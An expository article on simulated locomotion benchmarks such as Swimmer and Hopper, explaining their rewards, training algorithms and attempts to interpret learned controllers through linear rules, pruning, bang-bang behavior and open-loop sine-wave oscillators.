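# Simulated Locomotion Tasks such as Swimmer and Hopper as Testbeds for Understanding Learned Robot Controllers

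## The simulated robots and what it means to explain their controllers

In a simulated locomotion task, a learning algorithm has to make a computer model of a jointed body move, usually forward and as fast as possible. The best-known tasks are Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. In the mid-2010s they became standard benchmarks for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Researchers still use them and their close relatives. For example, *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes experiments on 20 control tasks, some of them planar locomotion, from MuJoCo Playground, a benchmark suite that runs on graphics processors.

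Training on such a task produces a controller, also called a policy. This is a function, often a neural network, that turns measurements of the body into commands for its joints. The controller may work very well, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how. Some researchers therefore also use the benchmarks to study how learned controllers work. These controllers should be among the easiest to explain, because the bodies are small, most of the controller's inputs and outputs have a plain physical meaning, and anyone with an ordinary computer can rerun a trained controller, alter it or replace it with something simpler.

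### Swimmer and Hopper

All of these tasks run on MuJoCo (short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a physics engine that calculates how connected rigid parts move under torques, friction and collisions. It stores the body's state, meaning the positions and velocities of its parts, and updates it in short, fixed time steps. Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described MuJoCo in 2012, and DeepMind bought it in 2021 and made it open source the next year. Many researchers reach the tasks through Gymnasium, a Python library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, and the foundation recommends version 5 of each.

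In every task, the controller receives an observation, which is a list of numbers, mostly joint angles, body height and tilt, and their velocities. It then outputs an action, which here is one torque per driven joint. MuJoCo simulates the body's motion under these torques for a few time steps, and the controller receives the next observation.

Swimmer is a chain of three rigid links in a two-dimensional pool of viscous fluid, with two driven joints between them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page, it has eight observations and two actions. The observations are the angle of the front link, the two joint angles, the velocity of the front tip along each of the two axes of the pool, and three angular velocities, one for the front link and one for each joint. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small charge for effort:

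reward = forward speed − 0.0001 × (sum of the squared torques)

Neither torque can exceed 1, so the penalty is at most 0.0002 per step, and the reward is in practice the speed of one point near the front of the body, rather than of the center of mass. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (2022) places that point at the "neck", the joint nearest the head, and says it was chosen to simplify the calculation. No condition ends a Swimmer run early, so every run lasts 1,000 steps of 0.04 seconds, or 40 seconds of swimming.

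Hopper is a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and three driven hinges join them. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives it eleven observations and three actions. Five observations describe posture: the height of the torso, its tilt and the three joint angles. The other six are velocities: forward, vertical, and the turning speeds of the torso and the three joints. The reward has an extra term:

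reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for every step on which Hopper has not fallen. Hopper counts as fallen if its torso, which starts at a height of 1.25 meters, drops to 0.7 meters or below, or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. A fall ends the run, and so does any other state value that leaves a very wide permitted range. Otherwise, the run lasts 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, or 8 seconds in total.

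The total reward from one run is its return. A Hopper that only stands for the full 8 seconds gets a return of about 1,000. The Farama Foundation sets the reward threshold at 3,800, which works out to an average speed of roughly 2.8 meters per second with no fall. Swimmer loses a little time after a bad stroke but can carry on from any position. Hopper's controller has to solve balance and propulsion together, because after a bad landing it earns no more reward for the rest of the run.

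The default observations for both robots leave out horizontal position, so a controller has to act the same way wherever the body is. They also leave out the time, so a controller with no memory cannot time its strokes by counting steps, and any rhythm must come from the interaction between controller and body. Hopper also has no sensor for ground contact, so its controller can detect whether the foot is on the floor only from the body's height, its angles and their velocities.

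### The larger bodies, and why versions matter

The table gives the default sizes of four larger bodies, from the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages.

| Task | Body | Observations | Actions | What ends a run before 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | planar runner with one front and one back leg | 17 | 6 | nothing |
| Walker2D | planar biped, in effect a Hopper with a second leg | 17 | 6 | torso height outside 0.8–2.0, or tilt beyond 1 radian |
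| Ant | four-legged, in three dimensions | 105 | 8 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, in three dimensions | 348 | 17 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 |

These figures hold for version 5 only. Ant had 27 observations by default in version 4, and version 5 adds 78 contact forces on its body parts. The change to Walker2D matters more for explaining a gait. In versions 2 to 4, its left foot had friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, and version 5 set both to 1.9. If a controller trained in an older version limps, the cause may be this difference in friction rather than anything the network learned.

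*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a separate set of MuJoCo tasks that shares some of the same names. Its Swimmer can have any number of links, and the two standard versions have six and fifteen, which gives them five and fourteen driven joints. The Swimmer is rewarded for bringing its nose to a target, not for speed. The Hopper has four actions and fifteen observations, starts in a random pose, and the episode continues after a fall. Results for "Swimmer" may therefore come from a robot with two driven joints or five, and results for "Hopper" may come from a task that ends when the robot falls or one that continues.

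### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning starts from a controller with random weights. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, state the goal in its usual form. The algorithm looks for weights that maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In their set-up the network does not fix each torque exactly. It gives the center of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws the torque from that curve, so the body keeps trying small variations. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make the variations that paid off more likely, and repeats. The process can stall. Duan and colleagues mention two habits that look like good solutions early on, when the body cannot yet travel far without falling: staying at the starting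 point, and diving forward slowly.

Many of the controllers that researchers have tried to explain were trained with one of three algorithms. PPO (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) collects a batch of experience with the current controller and updates on it several times. Its clipped objective removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 percent. SAC (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018) reuses experience stored earlier in training and rewards the controller for randomness in its actions as well as for success at the task. TD3 (*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, 2018) also learns from stored experience. It keeps two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high.

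The training methods all depend on chance, both in the network's starting weights and in the actions they try. A number called the random seed determines these chance elements, and different seeds can produce different controllers for the same body. An explanation of one trained network therefore can't be assumed to apply to networks trained with other seeds until someone repeats the analysis on them.

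How much is there to explain? Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, used TD3 to train a HalfCheetah controller with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size. The same layout for Hopper, with eleven inputs and three outputs, has this many adjustable numbers (each unit has one weight per input and one constant):

- inputs to first layer: 11 × 256 + 256 = 3,072
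- first layer to second: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
- second layer to torques: 256 × 3 + 3 = 771

The network has 69,635 parameters in total. The simplest alternative is a linear rule, which makes each torque a weighted sum of the eleven observations. That takes 3 × 11 = 33 weights, about one two-thousandth as many. Nearly 95 percent of the network's parameters sit between the two hidden layers, whose units, unlike the observations and torques, have no physical names. Smaller networks can also control Hopper. Schulman and colleagues used two layers of 64 units, which for Hopper comes to 5,123 parameters, excluding the few that set the amount of noise. The larger network's size therefore reflects convention in the field at least as much as what hopping requires.

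### Three things an explanation can be about

A trained controller never acts alone. Its torques move the body, the new state of the body produces the next observation, and that observation produces the next torques. This arrangement is a closed loop. Its opposite, open-loop control, sends out commands on a fixed schedule whatever the body does. Let s stand for the state of the body, o(s) for the observation, π for the controller and f for the physics. One step of the closed loop is then

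next s = f(s, π(o(s)))

The question "how does it hop?" can be about the computation inside π, the mapping from observation to action that π implements, or the motion of body and controller together, which comes from applying the whole right-hand side repeatedly. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

An explanation of the internal computation describes what particular units or groups of units do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these mechanisms inside neural networks, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews its tools. One of them is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues advise treating probe results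 only as hypotheses.

This caution matters especially for Hopper, because its eleven observations fix the whole state of the body except for horizontal position (and very high velocities, which the task clips). Those inputs determine whether the foot touches the ground, how far the knee has bent and whether the body is rising. A flexible enough probe on the first hidden layer will very likely find any of these, whether or not the later layers use them.

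Causal intervention is the stronger tool. The researcher changes something inside the network, reruns the simulation, and sees how the movement changes. In a language model, the effect is often visible in the next word. Here a single pass through the network yields one set of torques that lasts 8 milliseconds, so the researcher has to hold the change in place for many steps and watch the gait. Hopper's limits are tight, and many kinds of arbitrary damage will tip it past 11 degrees, so a fall after silencing some units is weak evidence about what those units were for. Sharkey and colleagues also note that a disturbed network may behave oddly simply because it has left the range of conditions it trained on. The evidence is much stronger when the researcher correctly predicts a specific change, such as a longer flight or a slower stroke, and equally large changes to other units do not produce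 it.

Explaining how a controller maps observations to actions does not require looking inside its network. The usual method is to fit a surrogate model, such as a linear rule, a decision tree or a short formula, that imitates the trained controller and is simple enough for people to read. Researchers judge the surrogate by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the original. They can compare the torques that the two produce on the same recorded observations, or use the surrogate to control the body and compare returns.

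The two measures can disagree badly because a controller runs in a closed loop, where its torques affect the states it encounters next. In a recording, those states come from the original controller, which keeps returning the body to familiar ones. When a surrogate controls the body, its own errors can accumulate. If they let the torso drift by a thousandth of a radian per step, the run ends after 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, even though the torques matched almost perfectly at every recorded moment. A surrogate may also copy the torques poorly and still hop well, because certain kinds of error do little to disrupt the body's motion, which makes it a good controller but a poor explanation of the original one.

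Explaining the motion means explaining the whole loop of controller, body and surroundings. Steady hopping or swimming often settles into a limit cycle, a repeating motion to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The interesting questions are what keeps the cycle going, what restores it, and how much the controller contributes compared with the springiness of a leg or the drag of the fluid. Recordings of undisturbed motion provide little evidence about this, so the evidence has to come from pushing the body and watching it recover, changing its mass or friction, or replacing the controller with a fixed schedule to see how much of the motion remains.

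A network's internal computation, the mapping it implements, and the resulting gait are easy to confuse because they constrain each other, though only loosely. Two networks can compute the same mapping in different ways internally. Two different mappings can produce nearly the same gait, since a body on a limit cycle visits only a narrow band of states and the controllers may disagree everywhere else. Making the friction under the feet uniform can also change the gait without changing the mapping.

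### The case for small bodies, and the main worry

The most obvious reason to work on such small tasks is that the physical meaning of each input is known. When a rule for Hopper puts a large weight on the fifth observation, the Gymnasium documentation identifies that number as the angle of the foot joint, in radians. Someone studying an image classifier or a language model first has to work out what the internal quantities stand for, whereas on Hopper this is necessary only from the first hidden layer onward.

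The next reason to use these tasks is that they need little computation. Schulman and colleagues chose seven MuJoCo tasks for their parameter search because they wanted a "computationally cheap benchmark", and trained for one million steps on each. For Hopper, at the current step length, a million steps is a little over two hours of simulated time. It is therefore practical to train twenty controllers from twenty seeds, which is the direct way to find out whether a mechanism is general or an accident of one run. Sharkey and colleagues would like the field to settle on "model organisms", networks that many groups study in depth as biologists study fruit flies. Their criteria include open code, low cost, a training process that others can repeat, and several copies from different seeds. The MuJoCo tasks meet these criteria well, though results can shift slightly between releases of the simulator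 because the order of arithmetic operations changes, so an exact rerun requires the same release as well as the same seed.

Researchers can also follow the effects of an intervention, such as silencing a unit, for the whole 8 or 40 seconds of a simulation and repeat the test from many starting states. On a physical robot, each fall during these tests could require a repair.

Explanations of locomotion controllers can also be checked against an answer worked out in advance, which few other areas of interpretability have. People studied animal and human gaits long before anyone trained a network to run, and Yasui and colleagues take from biomechanics the expectation that a running controller should show recurring parts of a stride, such as stance (foot on the ground) and swing (foot in the air). But Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who interpret a unit from the inputs that activate it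 most may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. Someone who looks for stance and swing in a HalfCheetah could easily make this mistake.

These tasks may fail the remaining criterion on Sharkey and colleagues' list, that a model organism should be representative of a broad range of systems. The main worry is that the tasks are too easy. Researchers would like to find internal models of the body, memory, planning, or switches between skills, but training doesn't push a network to develop any of these if the task can be done without them. In Swimmer and Hopper, the controller receives nearly the full state at every step, including velocities, so it doesn't need to remember anything. Duan and colleagues did build tasks that withhold velocities, so that the agent has to infer them, but only for simpler systems such as a pole on a cart.

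Direct evidence supports the worry. The appendix of *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) contains a program of about thirty lines that solves Swimmer with two sine waves. Linear rules also do well on both Swimmer and Hopper. In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) report that on eight MuJoCo tasks, short evolved programs matched or beat deep reinforcement learning wherever the body had three actions or fewer, which includes Swimmer and Hopper. The neural networks did better on bodies with more actions.

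Vacher and colleagues also made HalfCheetah's task harder without changing its body by adding five kinds of obstacle, including a wall, a low tunnel and a staircase with holes. Skill on one obstacle did not carry over to the others. On the wall, agents that had trained on it scored 736 on average, while agents that had trained on any other obstacle scored at most 75. A controller that handles all five must contain something like separate skills and a way to choose between them, which plain forward running does not require.

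Sharkey and colleagues call the general problem "streetlight interpretability". Researchers pick tasks because they are simple to define and study, and the successes then give a false impression of how hard the rest will be. Simulation adds another problem because its physics can be flawed. Tassa and colleagues observe that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting such flaws, and they kept revising their tasks until they were satisfied that the agents could no longer do so. If a flaw remains, even a fully accurate explanation of the controller may describe how it exploits that flaw.

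These points affect how widely an explanation of a Hopper controller applies, not whether it is correct. Larger bodies help with this because version 5 of the Gymnasium tasks accepts other body models. An example in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* loads ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, into the Ant task. For the small bodies, the obvious check is to train the simplest controller that could work and see what the larger controller's 69,635 parameters add to its 33.

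## Linear controllers that match neural networks on Swimmer and Hopper

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, ran this check on six of the MuJoCo tasks. Most researchers at the time trained multi-layer networks on these tasks and assumed that running and hopping needed them. The simplest controller in the paper is a linear rule:

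action = W × observation + b

The gain matrix W has one row per torque and one column per observation, and b adds a constant to each torque. With the constants included, Hopper's rule has 36 numbers and Swimmer's has 18.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a slightly richer controller, which first turns the observation into a list of features:

feature i = sin(Pᵢ · observation / ν + φᵢ)

The algorithm draws the numbers in Pᵢ and the shift φᵢ at random once, then keeps them fixed. The parameter ν sets how sharply the features respond to changes in the observation. Training adjusts only a linear rule on top of the features, so this random-feature controller is in effect a two-layer network with a frozen first layer.

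The table compares both controllers with neural networks trained by TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The network scores are public results from the website of OpenAI Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium. The last column gives the scores of the best linear rules that Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found a year later in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*.

| Task | Linear, 2017 | Random features, 2017 | Network (TRPO) | Linear, 2018 |
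|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker2D | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

On Hopper, the 2017 linear rule scored within 17 points, or half a percent, of the network. On Swimmer, it scored almost three times as much as the network, for a reason that has little to do with networks. The scores in the 2018 column are somewhat inflated because they are the best results across all the training settings that Mania and colleagues tried. All the scores come from early versions of the tasks, so they are not directly comparable with scores on version 5.

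### Training by random search

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their linear rules with a gradient method closely related to TRPO. Mania and colleagues used something simpler, which they call augmented random search. It makes random changes to the weights, runs the body, and moves the weights toward the changes that paid off. One round goes as follows:

1. Take the current matrix M, which is all zeros at the start of training.
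2. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
3. For each δ, run the body once with M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
4. Rank the matrices δ by the better of their two returns and keep the top K.
5. Update the weights, adding up over the K matrices kept:

new M = M + (α / Kσ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋) δ

Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the 2K returns. If Swimmer's return is 300 with M + νδ and 200 with M − νδ, M moves in the direction of δ in proportion to the difference of 100. Swapping the two returns would reverse the step. Dividing by σ keeps the steps from becoming too large late in training, when a small change in the weights can make a good runner fall and the returns vary widely.

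The fuller version of the method also normalizes each observation by subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation. To reach a return of 3,120 on Hopper, the search needed 89,493 runs on average without normalization, 3,013 with it, and 1,973 when it also discarded the worst directions. Normalization probably helps because Hopper's torso height stays close to one value while its joint velocities vary widely, so without it, equal random changes to the weights have very unequal effects on the torques.

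Swimmer needed none of this, as the plainest version reached a return of 325 after an average of 100 runs, while the linear rule of Rajeswaran and colleagues took 1,450 runs. The plainest version has no constant term, so 16 numbers are enough to swim well. Researchers still use Swimmer as a quick test for such methods. In *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023), a linear rule solves the task after 111,000 simulation steps, or 111 full runs.

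On Hopper and the other bodies that can fall, the bonus for staying upright led the search to settle on controllers that stood still for the whole 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and put it back for the final scores. That choice is part of the reason these controllers hop.

A linear rule takes so little compute to train that the training could be repeated with 100 random seeds per task, where most papers used between three and six. The results varied from seed to seed, as they do for networks. With settings already tuned for each task, about 70 percent of the seeds gave a good controller, except on Walker2D, where only about 20 percent did. Some of the failed runs were slow and would have succeeded with more training. Others had settled on a poor way of moving that small changes to the weights could not improve. On Humanoid, different seeds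 produced controllers that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

### Why networks scored badly on Swimmer

*Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* attributes the network's low score (131 against 366) to the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, rather than to networks being unsuited to swimming. With the usual γ of 0.99, a reward at step 1,000 counts only about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) times as much as one at the first step. The weights add up to about 100 steps' worth of reward, so the algorithm in effect optimizes the first few seconds of a 40-second swim.

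Throwing the tail forward scores best in those first seconds. It gives the neck, where the task measures speed, a higher peak speed than snake-like swimming ever does. In one resulting behavior, the body ends up folded into a U and can't generate any more speed. The return over the full run is poor, but the discounted return, which the algorithm maximizes, is higher than that of the snake-like stroke.

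Setting γ to 0.9999 fixes the problem, because the last step then counts about 90 percent as much as the first. With this setting, four standard algorithms, including TRPO, trained networks to returns above 300, although two were somewhat unstable. Moving the speed measurement from the neck to the head also fixes the problem. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed the short-sighted behavior of standard algorithms on Swimmer to discounting.

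Discounting doesn't affect random search, which compares whole runs by their undiscounted return. The 2017 linear rule is a less clear case because Rajeswaran and colleagues trained it with a gradient method. Their stated goal is average reward per step, without a discount, but they still use a discount factor to estimate how good each action was. Either way, the score differences in the Swimmer row of the table reflect the training objectives at least as much as the controllers.

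Even a correct, detailed analysis of the hidden units in the network that scored 131 would only explain how it throws the tail. It would reveal nothing about how networks coordinate a swimming stroke, because this network does not swim for long. The network is not defective, since it is a good solution to the problem it was trained to solve.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied the structure of networks trained on four tasks, including Swimmer, with γ at 0.99. They chose network sizes that they considered able to reach near state-of-the-art returns. Their Swimmer networks averaged returns of 113 with PPO and 51 with SAC, and the best reached 133. Comparison with a linear controller that takes 100 runs to train would have shown that 113 was far too low. In the SAC runs, Swimmer was the exception to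 an otherwise consistent pattern across tasks, but it is impossible to tell from those runs whether this reflects something about swimming or the networks' failure to learn to swim.

### Reading a gain matrix

The attraction of a linear rule is that its weights can be read directly. The following example is invented, and real Hopper weights will differ. It shows the part of one row of W that connects the torso's tilt and tilt speed to the torque at the hip:

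hip torque = −6 × tilt − 0.8 × tilt speed + 0.3

Tilt is in radians and is positive when the torso leans forward. A negative torque turns the torso back. The other nine observations are left out.

| Tilt | Tilt speed | Torque from the rule | Torque applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.15 | +1.5 | −1.8 | −1 |

The constant in the rule sets the target tilt, a slight forward lean. In the first row of the table, the torque is zero at a tilt of 0.05, so the rule can be rewritten as −6 × (tilt − 0.05) − 0.8 × tilt speed. This is a PD controller, which combines a pull toward a target with a brake on speed. In the second row, the torso leans too far forward and the rule pushes it back. In the third, the lean is the same but the torso is already returning, so the rule brakes gently to avoid overshooting. Since 0.8 divided by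 6 is about 0.13, the rule acts on the tilt that the torso would reach 0.13 seconds later, about 17 control steps, if it kept turning at its present speed.

The weights have different units, so a weight of 6 is not necessarily more important than a weight of 0.8. Comparing their importance requires multiplying each weight by how much its observation typically varies. If the matrix was trained on normalized observations, recovering the physical gains requires dividing each weight by its observation's standard deviation.

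The other difficulty, which is harder to get around, is that the observations rise and fall together in steady hopping. Suppose, in another invented example, that the hip always turns at twice the tilt speed in the opposite direction. A weight of −0.8 on tilt speed then produces exactly the same torques as a weight of +0.4 on hip speed. We could interpret the first as damping the torso and the second as reacting to the hip. We can't distinguish these interpretations from recordings of undisturbed hopping, but we can if a push breaks the link between the two speeds.

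### Torque limits

In the last row of the example, the rule outputs −1.8, but the simulator applies −1 because it cuts every torque off at its limit. Each torque is therefore either fixed at its lower limit, varying linearly, or fixed at its upper limit. With three torques, Hopper's "linear" controller can have up to 27 linear pieces. If the torques are nearly always at their limits, doubling every weight and constant changes almost nothing. In this case, which engineers call bang-bang control, the weights mainly determine when each torque switches from one limit to the other.

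Trained controllers often choose extreme actions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual continuous outputs with a choice between the two extremes of each action, on DeepMind Control Suite tasks that did not include Hopper or Swimmer. Across four algorithms, the restricted controllers generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones, which also chose extreme actions much of the time. Restricted controllers trained to imitate ordinary ones did surprisingly well on every task tested except Humanoid.

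Optimal control theory gives a reason. At each instant, the best action a between −1 and 1 is the one that maximizes

p · g · a − cost(a)

where g is the effect of the action on the body's state and p is the value of a small change in that state for future reward. If actions cost nothing, this is a straight line in a, and its highest point is always at one end. With a cost of k × a², the best action is p · g / 2k, cut off at the limits, so a moderate torque is best only when p · g is smaller than 2k in size. For Hopper k is 0.001 and for Swimmer 0.0001, which probably leaves only a narrow band in which a moderate torque is worth choosing. On a cart-and-pole task with a charge for effort, the controllers restricted to extremes did lose reward, because they could not use small forces to hold the pole still.

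The training method also matters. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a walking model with 80 simulated muscles and found that 89 percent of its commands were within 5 percent of a limit. The figure was still 84 percent with the exploration noise set to zero, so random exploration was not the main cause. For 82 percent of the commands, the network's average output was outside the permitted range. In a version of the same model driven by 14 motors, only about 10 percent of the commands were near a limit.

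He and colleagues traced much of the effect to the entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that many PPO programs calculate before the output is squeezed into the permitted range. In a matched comparison on the muscle model, 71 percent of commands were near a limit with the usual bonus, 30 percent with no bonus, and 19 percent with a bonus calculated on the final action. The controller trained with no bonus had the highest return, even though it was not the one that stayed furthest from the limits. Bang-bang behavior in a trained network may therefore come from a detail of the training code and have little to do with the body.

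Fitting a linear rule to a network's raw outputs means fitting differences that have no effect on the body. Raw outputs of 3 and 30, for example, both produce a torque of 1. It is better to compare the torques after the cut-off and check whether the switches happen at the same moments. Researchers should also count how many of a trained linear rule's torques end up at a limit before interpreting its weights as graded responses.

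### Pushes, falls and narrow starting states

Each run of the standard tasks begins in nearly the same pose, and a run of Hopper or Walker2D ends soon after the body starts to fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that controllers trained this way work only near the states they usually visit. Their Walker2D walked very well when it started upright and near its normal stride, but small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up. Their Swimmer could not turn back to its original heading after they changed it.

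They then redesigned the tasks. Some runs of the new Walker2D task began with the body lying on the ground, the Swimmer started with random headings, and a fall no longer ended the run. They also changed the physics, for instance by making the bodies heavier or the joints weaker. The new reward for Hopper was

forward speed − 3 × (height − desired height)² − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

which has no bonus for survival and charges a hundred times more for effort than the standard task. Hopper learned to get up from the ground and then hop forward.

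To measure robustness, the researchers pushed Hopper and Walker2D for half a second along the direction of travel, turned the Swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and recorded how far each body traveled. None of the controllers had been trained with such disturbances. Controllers trained from diverse starting states did best, and the random-feature controllers were more robust than the linear ones. On the redesigned Walker2D task, a controller with 500 random features scored highest and a neural network came second. The linear controller also learned to get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait.

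That last result suggests that the brittleness came mainly from the training conditions and only partly from the form of the controller. It also limits what a gain matrix can show. Training from narrow starts tests the weights only in the states of a normal stride, where the observations vary together and many different matrices give the same torques. A weight that looks like a balance reflex may therefore never have corrected a stumble. Diverse starts also test the weights in states where the observations no longer vary together, which makes the resulting controllers both better and more suitable for interpretation.

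### Does a trained network compute the simple rule?

A linear controller with 36 parameters can match the score of a neural network with 69,635 parameters on Hopper. This shows that the task has a simple solution, but the network may well have learned a different one.

Cohan and colleagues studied networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible observations into regions, and inside each region it is exactly a linear rule with its own W and b. As the body moves, the controller crosses from region to region. For HalfCheetah, they recorded a path from the finished controller and counted the crossings along it at different stages of training. The count rose by only about 50 percent over training. The regions were about as dense along paths produced by random actions, so training had not concentrated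 them around the gait.

A trained network is therefore a large collection of linear rules. Their matrices might all be nearly identical, or they might fall into a few groups, one for each part of the stride. One can test this directly by extracting W in every region that the body visits, comparing the matrices, and repeating the comparison after a push. If the matrices barely differ, even after the push, the network computes something close to one linear rule.

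Attempts to copy networks into simpler controllers have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted linear rules, decision trees and small networks to large trained networks, about 5,000 times on MuJoCo tasks. Their best method on these tasks let the copy control the body while the original network supplied the correct action for each state the copy reached. This worked better than imitating recordings of the original, as expected, because errors build up in a closed loop. On average, the copies still performed worse than the originals on MuJoCo, though they almost always matched them on simpler control tasks. The MuJoCo average covers several robots and several kinds of copy, so it does not show how well a linear controller can copy a Hopper network.

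An earlier paper by the same group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), reports that decision trees with at most 64 nodes matched the original networks on Swimmer and HalfCheetah but failed to control Hopper and Walker2D. A fall does not end the run in Swimmer or HalfCheetah, but it does in the other two. A tree this size can produce at most 32 different sets of torques, one for each end point, and balance probably needs torques that vary more smoothly. A linear rule provides such torques with far fewer numbers. The failure on Hopper is therefore better evidence of the limits of trees than of the network's complexity.

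Pruning, which removes parts of a network and checks whether it still works, gives a more direct estimate of how large a network Hopper needs. In *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Guenter and Sideris (2025) pruned during training. They started with a large SAC controller that had an extra network to expand the observation into many learned features. They attached a random on-off switch to each hidden unit, and the algorithm learned the probability that the switch is on, with a penalty for network size. They deleted a unit once its probability fell close to zero. The table gives the number of parameters needed to run each finished Hopper controller and its best score late in training.

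| Controller | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, no pruning | 924,000 | 3,699 |
| Light pruning | 55,000 | 3,659 |
| Medium pruning | 15,000 | 3,515 |
| Heavy pruning | 8,000 | 3,470 |
| Standard SAC network | 71,000 | 3,197 |

On Hopper, heavy pruning removed more than 99 percent of the parameters and lowered the score by about 6 percent. The same setting left 21,000 parameters for HalfCheetah, 41,000 for Ant and 50,000 for Walker2D, so Hopper needed the fewest. The pruned controllers also scored higher than the standard SAC network, although they benefited from the learned features.

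These sizes are loose upper limits on what hopping requires, since 8,000 parameters is still more than 200 times the size of the linear rule that scored 3,651 on an older version of the task. They also don't show which parts an ordinary trained network relies on to hop. Guenter and Sideris deleted units while the controller was still learning, so the remaining units could compensate, and the small network may hop by a different mechanism than the large one would have developed. Identifying what a finished network relies on would require removing units after training, with the other weights frozen.

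## Oscillators that ignore the state: how much sensing hopping and walking need

A linear rule with 36 numbers can make Hopper hop, but it still reads all eleven observations at every step. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues tested how well a controller performs without those observations. Their controller gives each joint a sine wave to follow, and the waves depend on time, not on what the body does. The design imitates central pattern generators, the nerve circuits that produce rhythmic movement in animals.

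### A sine wave for each joint

At any moment, the target angle for joint i is

target angleᵢ = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The amplitude a sets how far the target swings, the offset b sets the middle of the swing, and the phase shift φ sets how far the joint runs ahead of the others. The clock θ advances at one of two speeds:

- ω_swing while sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) is positive
- ω_stance the rest of the time

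All joints share these two speeds, and each joint spends half of its cycle at each. Every cycle therefore lasts π/ω_swing + π/ω_stance, and the joints cannot drift out of step. "Swing" and "stance" are only labels, because the equation has no term for ground contact and two joints of the same leg can be in different halves of their cycles at the same time.

Raffin published tuned values for HalfCheetah in a short program, *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*. The back thigh has an amplitude of 1.123, an offset of −0.114 and no phase shift. The clock runs at 3.865 cycles per second in swing and 4.622 in stance, so the swing half of each cycle takes 0.129 seconds and the stance half takes 0.108.

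| Time (seconds) | sin(θ + φ) | Target angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.114 |
| 0.065 | 1 | 1.009 |
| 0.129 | 0 | −0.114 |
| 0.183 | −1 | −1.237 |
| 0.238 | 0 | −0.114 |

The thigh repeats this about 4.2 times per second. It never reaches the lowest target because the joint's limit stops it at about −0.5 radians. In effect, the target sets how hard the motor pulls and in which direction.

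Raffin and colleagues searched for good parameter values with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws 30 sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the body with each set, and moves the distribution toward the sets with the highest returns. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have increased returns. Like augmented random search, it compares whole runs, so it avoids the discounting problem that hampered the gradient methods on Swimmer.

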